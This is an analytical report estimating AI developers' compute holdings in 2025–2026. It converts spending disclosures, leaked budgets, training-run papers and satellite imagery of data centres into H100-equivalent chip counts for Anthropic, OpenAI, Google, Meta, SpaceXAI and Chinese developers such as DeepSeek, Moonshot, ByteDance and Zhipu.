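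Parekh also gives enough detail to reconstruct the first two quarters of 2025. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of its $376 million revenue in the first quarter, and its compute costs quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

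| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | about $0.94 billion | 2.51 × $376 million |
| April to June 2025 | about $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion ÷ 4 |
| July to December 2025 | about $5.0 billion | $7.4 billion less the first half |
| January to March 2026 | about $3.3 billion | $8.945 billion less the second quarter |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | Reported directly |
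| July to September 2026 | about $9.9 billion | 58% of $17 billion |

These figures support Epoch's estimate for the end of 2024. Spending in the first quarter of 2025 ran at $3.8 billion a year. Costs rose by almost half from that quarter to the next, so the annual rate at the end of 2024 was probably nearer $3.1 billion. At Epoch's price, that amount would rent about 180,000 H100e, which is somewhat below Epoch's median but well inside its interval.

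They also show that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in 2025, with about two-thirds of its expense for the year falling in the second half. By the end of December, it was probably spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $24 billion. Accounting for timing therefore raises Anthropic's spending from 42% to about 50% of OpenAI's, which still leaves a gap.

Cheaper chips could account for the rest. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, $12 billion a year comes to about $1.15 per H100e-hour, compared with the roughly $1.57 that OpenAI paid for its 1.74 million. A difference of this size is plausible, since the industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Anthropic could also have had a smaller fleet. At OpenAI's price, $12 billion would rent only about 870,000 H100e, close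 to the bottom of Epoch's interval. The top of the interval, 1.72 million, would require a price of about $0.80, half of what OpenAI paid. The filing therefore makes the lower half of the interval look more likely than the upper half.

Either way, OpenAI very probably had more compute. If the errors in Epoch's two estimates were unrelated, the chance that OpenAI was ahead would be about 90%. OpenAI also raised about 50% more money in 2025, and Epoch considers OpenAI's lead almost certain.

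### Why 2026 spending is harder to convert

Anthropic's compute costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this with growth of about 3x a year at OpenAI. Leaked figures were again fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), press reports put Anthropic's spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, while the accounts show $3.3 billion and $5.6 billion.

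The number of chips this money rents is much less clear. Epoch reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and some later deals cost far more than that rise would imply. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 Epoch assumed for Meta's 2025 contracts.

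Anthropic's third-quarter spending would rent about 1 million H100e at the October rate, or 3 million at $1.50. The lower figure of 1 million is implausible because Anthropic probably had more than that before the price rise and has since taken over the chips in Colossus 1, but its average price could be almost anywhere between those two rates. Outsiders need a good idea of when a developer signed its contracts to make use of a spending figure, and for 2026 they mostly lack one.

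Contracts can also end early. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 under the Colossus agreements, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Compute rented on these terms could therefore drop out of Anthropic's total within a quarter. Forlini puts the potential value of all Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

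Anthropic's future commitments are a poor guide to its present compute. Rubio-Licht puts them at more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Other published totals are lower. Global Data Center Hub explains that the filing contains several overlapping measures that can't simply be added up, including $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years. Anthropic usually orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so most of these sums are for chips that were not running in 2026.

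OpenAI has not published a comparable filing. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, because newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar. The rise in rental prices makes this inference less certain.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

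Google, Meta and SpaceX own their chips, and their totals are fairly well known from chipmakers' sales records and company statements. It is uncertain how much of the total at Google and Meta goes to their AI laboratories.

Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of Google's 4.98 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, though she did not specify whether she was counting dollars, electricity or chips. Some of that half still belongs to DeepMind's total, because business customers use its Gemini models through Google Cloud. DeepMind's share of the whole is:

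(cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half) + (internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal half)

With Epoch's medians, this is (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%, or 1.58 million H100e. The 50% comes from Google. The 35% (range 20% to 61%) and the 57% (range 40% to 81%) are guesses. Epoch's main argument for keeping the 35% low is that Gemini had fewer business customers than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and probably needed less than 1 million H100e to serve them.

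The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, offer a clue to how much DeepMind spends on research compute. They list $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which consist mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute. Google's own TPUs are cheaper than rented Nvidia chips, so DeepMind could have matched OpenAI's research compute for less money. But Alphabet's figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and the company doesn't say how much of it pays for chips.

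SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind uses about 40% of all Google's compute for training. That is hard to reconcile with the statement from Google's finance chief. If half goes to the cloud business and 40% to training, only 10% remains for Gemini's consumer users, search, advertising, maps and everything else.

Meta has published no official figure for the share of its compute that goes to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch's median guess is that the laboratory has 52% of Meta's running chips, with a range from 33% to 81%. The laboratory's share could be large even though Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, because some of that spending is unrelated to AI. For example, if AI accounts for 70% of capital spending, the core business accounts for 51%, and the 30% unrelated to AI all belongs to the core business, then systems for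 recommending posts and advertisements take only 21%. That is less than a third of the AI spending, and the laboratory could have the rest. SemiAnalysis estimates that the laboratory received about half of the compute Meta added in 2025, while other analysts, in passing remarks on a podcast, put the recommendation systems at 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

It is easier to put an upper bound on Meta's rented compute, using the accounts of its supplier CoreWeave. Meta had agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Yet in the first quarter of 2026, only CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of its roughly $2 billion revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year at that point. Epoch estimates a 25% chance that Meta was not yet using any rented compute at the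 end of 2025.

Epoch's figures for the end of 2024 are less well supported for both laboratories. It estimates that DeepMind had 25% to 75% of Google's compute, but calls this a "fairly unprincipled guess". Its range for Meta's share is similar, but draws on at least one firm fact, which is that Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its most advanced models, equal to roughly 15% of its AI compute at the time.

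SpaceXAI is the simplest case because it was the only user of the Colossus sites until May 2026. Epoch counts 554,000 H100e there at the end of 2025, based largely on company statements, and gives a one in three chance that part of the next block of chips was already running. The rest of SpaceXAI's compute, about 61,000 H100e, is rented. SpaceX's accounts suggest that the laboratory spent at most about $3 billion on cloud services in 2025, enough to rent 171,000 H100e for the year at $2 an hour each. The real figure is probably far lower because the $3 billion includes other infrastructure. Epoch's launch announcement gave a total of 615,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, slightly below the 635,000 now in its documentation.

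SpaceX's published power capacity is a partial check on the Colossus chip counts. According to Epoch, the two sites held about 200,000 Hopper and 250,000 Blackwell chips by April 2026. At the power figures Epoch uses for OpenAI, these chips would draw slightly over 0.8 GW of IT power. SpaceX stated a capacity of 1.0 GW at the end of March. The two figures agree if SpaceX's includes cooling or some spare capacity, so IT power remains uncertain even when a listed company publishes its capacity.

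### Compute that cloud partners run

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through a cloud company, such as Microsoft for OpenAI or Amazon for Anthropic. When customers go through a cloud company, it is debatable whether the chips that process their requests should count toward the developer's total compute.

The case for including them is that they run the developer's models and have usually earned it money, just as its own inference chips do. But the developer earns less from them and may not control them, in which case it could not switch them to research when demand is low, for example. This matters when estimating how much compute a company could put into its next model.

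The two companies also account for such sales differently. Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own, pays for the compute, and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of Microsoft's sales. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so its figure for Anthropic includes this compute, while its figure for OpenAI probably leaves it out.

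The missing amount could be large for OpenAI. Epoch suggests that Microsoft's chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper bound. An extra 25% would raise it from 1.74 million H100e to almost 2.2 million.

For Anthropic, Epoch starts from the $360 million that the company reportedly paid cloud companies in 2025 as their share of revenue. If they took 20% to 40% of each sale, the sales were worth $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch uses a figure of about $1 billion and estimates that serving these customers took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. A smaller cut would mean more sales, and so a larger share of compute. In May 2026 Epoch added about 25% to Anthropic's total to account for this compute, but by September it considered the compute already included.

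OpenAI's lead widens when partners' chips are counted the same way for both companies. On Epoch's published figures, Anthropic had 68% as much compute as OpenAI. The ratio falls to about 62% if partners' chips are excluded for both companies, and to about 55% if they are included for both. These ratios assume that the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo includes the chips that partners use to serve Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have left those chips out, as it does in its own accounts, in which case Anthropic's total is too low.

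## Papers, prospectuses and reporting on Chinese private developers

Chinese developers disclose less about their compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence on Moonshot AI is mainly press reports about individual deals, and the evidence on ByteDance is a leaked budget. DeepSeek has described some of its training runs in research papers. Zhipu discloses the most, because it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now has to publish accounts.

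### Moonshot's chip deals

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Its total compute is unknown, but reports from the second half of 2026 describe several attempts by the company to get Nvidia chips. The US government says that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models, as Ferreira reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026). Researchers have also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This kind of evidence can indicate which type of chip a developer used, but not how many.

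*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover 256 chips, or roughly 640 H100e. DeepSeek used more than three times as much compute to train a single model in 2024. Even if the documents are genuine, they probably cover only a small part of Moonshot's compute.

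Moonshot agreed to a larger deal, worth $150 million, for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but cancelled it after the United States announced its remote-access rule in November, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The compute this would have bought depends on the contract's length and price. Over one year at $2 per H100e-hour, $150 million would rent about 8,600 H100e. Over three years at $4.50, the price implied by Google's deal with SpaceX, it would rent only about 1,300. Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds, according to Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, but this does not establish that it obtained any.

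Shen reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model in July because it lacked the compute to serve them. This is good evidence that demand had outgrown Moonshot's supply of chips, but it is little help in estimating how many chips the company had, since a developer with ten times as many can also run short if its model is popular enough.

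### ByteDance's budget

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not a listed company. In May 2026, two unnamed people told the *South China Morning Post* that it had raised its planned capital spending for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. The earlier plan was 160 billion yuan (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). One source cited rising memory prices as a reason, so part of the increase would buy no extra compute.

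The number of chips this could pay for is:

chips = budget × share spent on AI chips ÷ price per chip

The share isn't public, so the table below assumes it is half, or $15 billion, and compares four cases. Epoch AI's central estimate of the H200's 2025 price was $26,000. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives an original price of $44,000 for the H100 and about $16,000 for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 38% of the H100's speed. *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) values a large order of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT at $2.56 billion, which also works out to $16,000 per chip. The 950DT's announced 8-bit speed is roughly half the H100's.

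| Chip and assumed price | Chips for $15 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H200 at $26,000 | 577,000 | 577,000 |
| H200 at $44,000 | 341,000 | 341,000 |
| Ascend 910B at $16,000 | 938,000 | 356,000 |
| Ascend 950DT at $16,000 | 938,000 | about 470,000 |

The cheaper Huawei chips give the highest chip count but not the most computing power. The share of the budget spent on chips matters about as much as the chip price. If that share were between 30% and 70%, ByteDance's total could be anywhere from about 205,000 to 808,000 H100e.

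ByteDance could hardly have bought this much inside China in 2026. The reported US limit of 100,000 H200s per company was well below these totals, and actual deliveries were far smaller. The 470,000 H100e figure for Huawei is almost 90% of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total production in 2025. Some of the budget therefore probably went to other chipmakers, to data centres abroad or to buildings and memory. ByteDance also may not have spent all of it on time, so the budget may overstate how much compute the company has.

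Capital spending can also leave out rented compute, because rent is normally an operating cost. The figure may therefore not cover chips that ByteDance rents, such as those in its Malaysian cluster.

Other leaked figures are harder to convert into estimates of compute. ByteDance's net profit fell slightly in the first half of 2026, to $20 billion, although its revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. That suggests heavy spending on AI and shows that the company could afford a $30 billion budget. But companies spread the cost of chips over several years, so one half-year's profit is weak evidence of how many they bought.

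ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). At the prices in the table, each dollar that moves from the H200 at $26,000 to the Ascend 950DT buys about 19% less computing power. An estimate of total computing power that assumed the old mix of chips would therefore be too high.

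### DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, gave an unusually precise figure for its V3 model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. The cluster had 2,048 chips, which gives the length of the run:

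2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

Neither the GPU-hours nor the cluster size gives DeepSeek's total stock of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could have done the same work in 12 days, so GPU-hours alone do not determine the size of the cluster. The stated cluster size covers only the chips used for this run, and others could have been serving users or running experiments. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million in DeepSeek's report is the number of GPU-hours times an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and it leaves out earlier research and test runs.

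Outsiders can check whether the GPU-hours are plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses for a given piece of text) for each token, or fragment of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

To do this in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each H800 would have to average about 340 trillion operations per second, or 17% of its peak 8-bit speed, which is quite achievable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure.

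These checks rule out an impossibly low claim, but not a moderately low one. In its estimate of Chinese demand for compute, ChinaTalk raises DeepSeek's figure by half, to about 4.2 million GPU-hours, arguing that Chinese laboratories benefit from looking efficient and appearing to need fewer chips while US officials are watching. At 4.2 million hours, the chips would have averaged about 12% of their peak speed, which is also possible. ChinaTalk's adjustment is a guess based on motives, and there is no direct evidence that DeepSeek understated this run. The experiments DeepSeek openly left out probably account for more missing compute than any understatement of the run itself.

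### The 50,000-chip estimate

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total chip stock comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would be H20s.

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
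| H20, by subtraction | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

Some people took the estimate to mean 50,000 H100s, which would double the total computing power. Even the lower total is about 12 times that of the cluster that trained V3. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, or about 3,000 H100e.

Patel and colleagues refer readers to a model they sell for the details, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. They put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. This roughly fits the mix in the table, since the chips alone would cost about $0.9 billion at Epoch AI's 2024 prices, and servers and networking would add several hundred million dollars. But the cost and the chip count presumably come from the same model, so the match probably adds little support.

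The H800 and H20 counts are plausible, since they would be about 9% of the H800s and 3% of the H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia legally sold to China by the end of 2024. The H100 count is the weakest part of the estimate because US controls covered the chip from October 2022, the year it came out. DeepSeek would probably have needed smugglers or a data centre abroad to get 10,000 of them. Without the H100s, the total drops to 14,500 H100e. The H20 count is also uncertain because DeepSeek still had many on order at the time. If none of the H20s had arrived and the H100s are also excluded, only the 10,000 H800s would remain.

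DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, so even a correct count would overstate the compute available for AI research.

Patel and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model it built on V3, gives no compute figure. They think the company left it out because it would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it had publicly suggested. That is possible, but many developers keep training compute secret, and the omission is weak evidence for any particular number of chips.

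DeepSeek's later papers give little information about how many chips it has. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats the figure of 2,048 H800s, which is consistent with almost any total above that. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no GPU-hours in its abstract or introduction, where the V3 report gave them. It gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger V4 model, which imply about three times as much pre-training arithmetic as V3. At V3's efficiency, that would take about 7.9 million H800-hours, or 160 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones. With the 20,000 H800s and H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate, it could have finished in 16 days. The paper is therefore consistent with both a modest stock of chips and a large one.

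Recent reporting is about future capacity and is not evidence of chips that were running in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be about 80,000 H100e, more than three times the SemiAnalysis total for early 2025. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, puts the planned size of a DeepSeek campus in the same region at 1 GW. If each Ascend needed 2 kW, about as much as Nvidia's GB200, these chips would use only about a third of that power.

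### Zhipu's accounts

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, makes the GLM models. It spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, of which 1.15 billion yuan went on computing service fees, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is about $160 million. The first half of 2025 had 4,344 hours, and DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per H800-hour is a reasonable starting price:

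$160 million ÷ ($2 × 4,344) ≈ 18,400 H100e

At a price of $1.50, the estimate is about 24,600 H100e, and at $3 it is about 12,300. These are six-month averages and, like the Anthropic estimate, assume that the compute was paid for around the clock. At $2, Zhipu's research compute was less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2024.

Zhipu's research spending then levelled off. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives 3.18 billion yuan for the whole year, so spending was almost the same in both halves. If computing fees kept their share of the total and each H100e cost $2 an hour, Zhipu was still renting about 18,000 H100e for research. Anthropic's compute spending, by contrast, rose steeply over the same year.

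The accounts also help estimate the compute that serves customers. Zhipu's cloud services brought in 190 million yuan of revenue and 36 million of gross profit, so they cost about 154 million yuan to provide. If Zhipu spent all of that on renting chips, it would cover only about 1,200 H100e at $2 an hour each. Most of Zhipu's revenue came from customers who run its models on their own computers, and those chips do not appear in its compute costs.

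Zhipu owns very little hardware by comparison. Its capital spending fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million yuan (about $10 million) in 2025, enough to buy at most about 400 H200s. A list of chip owners would therefore miss nearly all of Zhipu's compute.

Computing fees alone do not show the type of chip, its location or its hourly price. These gaps matter more for Zhipu than for an American developer, because Zhipu may rent a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips at prices far from $2 per H100e-hour. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, says it has been short of computing power since February 2026. It mentions the shortage alongside large price increases, which it presents to investors as a sign of strong demand, but does not say how many chips it lacks.

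MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The same conversion works, with the same weaknesses, wherever its accounts list computing fees separately from other research costs.

### Incentives to understate or overstate

The table ranks these sources by incentive to mislead, from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgement, and a source with a strong incentive to mislead may still be accurate.

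| Source | Incentive | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's audited spending | Penalties for false accounts | Small either way |
| SemiAnalysis on DeepSeek | Striking numbers attract readers, but errors may cost it customers | Somewhat too high |
| Unnamed people on ByteDance's budget | Unknown, though the company gains from looking committed to AI and to Chinese chips | Too high as a guide to chips in use |
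| DeepSeek's papers | A reputation for efficiency, and US scrutiny of its chips | Too low |
| US government on Moonshot | Support for tighter export controls | Too high for restricted chips |
| Moonshot on its own chips | Possible US penalties, and trouble with Beijing over imports | Too low for restricted chips |

DeepSeek's incentive probably affects what it leaves out more than the numbers it publishes, because other researchers can check a GPU-hour figure against the size of the model. Outsiders cannot make a similar check on Moonshot. The two parties with the strongest incentives disagree about its chips, and the rental documents that might have settled part of the question are also disputed.

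## Satellite images, permits and lists of clusters

A large data centre is visible from above even if its owner publishes nothing about it. Researchers use satellite images to date its construction and estimate how much power its computers can draw, then estimate the number of chips from that power. The images do not show who the tenant is or which chip model is installed, and they give only a rough indication of how heavily the chips are used.

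The main public database of this kind comes from Epoch AI and lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

### From buildings to megawatts

Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements and social media posts, and by searching images of places where it expects construction. Cooling units, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were added, but Epoch needs much sharper images to count the fans on each cooling unit.

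The fans matter because almost all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

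Permits are also useful for buildings under construction. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. Backup generators can often carry a site's full load, so their total capacity is a guide to the site's peak power. At the largest AI sites, they increasingly cover only part of the load, so Epoch compares their capacity with other evidence. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

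Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with another figure, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this suggests, because Epoch had tuned it on the same cases. A better guide is Epoch's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

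### From megawatts to chips

Epoch then divides IT power by the power each chip needs, as it did for OpenAI. If the owner has not disclosed the chip model, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. This works fairly well for Google, which mostly installs its own TPUs, but less well for a company with several suppliers.

The table shows how much the assumed chip matters at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates the site's IT power at 169 MW and assumes that it uses Nvidia H20 chips. The other rows apply ratios from Epoch's other estimates to the same power.

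| Assumed chip | H100e per MW | H100e at 169 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 190 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 560 | 94,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 690 | 117,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 750 | 127,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 1,210 | 204,000 |

If Alibaba had filled the site with Ascend 910Cs, the site would have almost three times as much computing power as Epoch estimates. The usual error in IT power is only a factor of 1.4, so an unknown chip model is normally the largest source of uncertainty.

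### Project Rainier

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, the main site of Project Rainier, is known to use Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is the tenant. The cooling model does not work there because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air, so there are no external cooling units to count. Epoch instead combines images with regulatory filings and company statements.

In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* matches that figure to the site's first seven buildings and assigns them 398 MW, which is enough for about 457,000 chips at roughly 871 watts each. Each later building of the same design adds about 57 MW.

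| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Evidence that the newest buildings were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1 to 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | Roofs complete for over five months |
| 23 December 2025 | 1 to 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | Roofs complete for over seven months, and generators that look finished |
| 23 March 2026 | 1 to 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took |
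| 19 October 2026 | 1 to 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Time since the roofs were complete |

The estimate for the end of 2025 is then:

626 MW ÷ 871 W ≈ 719,000 chips

719,000 × 0.656 H100e per chip ≈ 471,000 H100e

Epoch rounds this to about 700,000 chips and 470,000 H100e. The chip count is half of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon reported in February 2026, which is a plausible share for the largest customer's main site.

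The switch-on date is the weakest step in this estimate. If buildings 8 to 11 had not started operating by the end of 2025, the total at that point would have been 300,000 H100e. The October 2026 entry is even less certain, because Epoch's latest high-resolution image of the campus was from June.

Company statements do not settle the dates. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months of September 2024, about two months earlier than Epoch's date. The same article calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when most of the 30 buildings were unfinished. Epoch expected the campus to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

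Amazon has another large Trainium2 site, in Mississippi, but its tenant is less certain. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists it at 214,000 H100e, with Anthropic as the "speculative" user. If that is right, the site would add almost 50% to the end-2025 figure for Indiana. Images of the buildings cannot show who the tenant is, because Amazon's sites look much the same whoever rents them.

### The 2025 list of clusters

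Before Epoch AI began this work, the fullest public record was a list of clusters that researchers had compiled mainly from text. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted cluster names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. The researchers also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

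Pilz and colleagues found 501 systems from 2019 to 2025, and 225 older ones. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI system at the time. They estimated that they had found 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was very uneven. It included about 43% of Meta's H100s but only 3% of ByteDance's Hopper chips and none of Apple's.

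The United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list in March 2025 and China had about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1 when measured by 16-bit speed. In H100e, the United States had 850,000 and China had 110,000, a ratio of almost 8 to 1. The second ratio is higher probably because many Chinese entries lack an 8-bit speed, which is usually double the 16-bit speed.

Pilz and colleagues consider the national shares fairly reliable, because the list covered a similar fraction of capacity in both countries. For China, they checked this against annual totals from the market research firm IDC and found coverage of 10% to 20%. But when a list is this incomplete, adding one large system can change the shares a lot. China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 before falling again, and they could not tell whether that was a real change.

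Epoch AI maintained the list as its GPU clusters database, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows no update after 13 March 2026. The satellite database has largely replaced it. The satellite database's 99 sites cover a much larger share of world compute than the older list's 500 clusters, because it includes most of the largest new campuses and does not rely on owners to announce their chips. The older list is still the better source for systems built before 2024, most of which the newer database leaves out.

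### Why the method is weaker in China

Epoch used regulatory filings for the Indiana campus but lists none among its main sources for the Chinese sites discussed here. Chinese substations are also often indoors, which hides one of the usual signs of a data centre. Official announcements frequently omit the chip model, combine several sites or give the number of server racks, which is hard to convert into a number of chips. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, probably to avoid US sanctions.

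Outsiders also have trouble checking the Chinese entries that do exist. Pilz and colleagues withheld their search method for China and details that would identify individual systems. They feared losing their sources, because some Chinese web pages had disappeared or turned into malware after public reports cited them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, from a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch judged which buildings were running from water vapour, parked cars and the coloured traces that spinning fans leave in satellite images. These signs don't show how many machines are on, so Epoch multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. The share in use at the campus could be much higher or lower.

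Cooling equipment can also be idle for ordinary reasons. At Zhangbei in December 2025, Epoch saw what looked like snow in some of the fan openings, which suggests those units were off. A busy data centre may not need all its cooling in a cold winter, so this is weak evidence that chips were idle.

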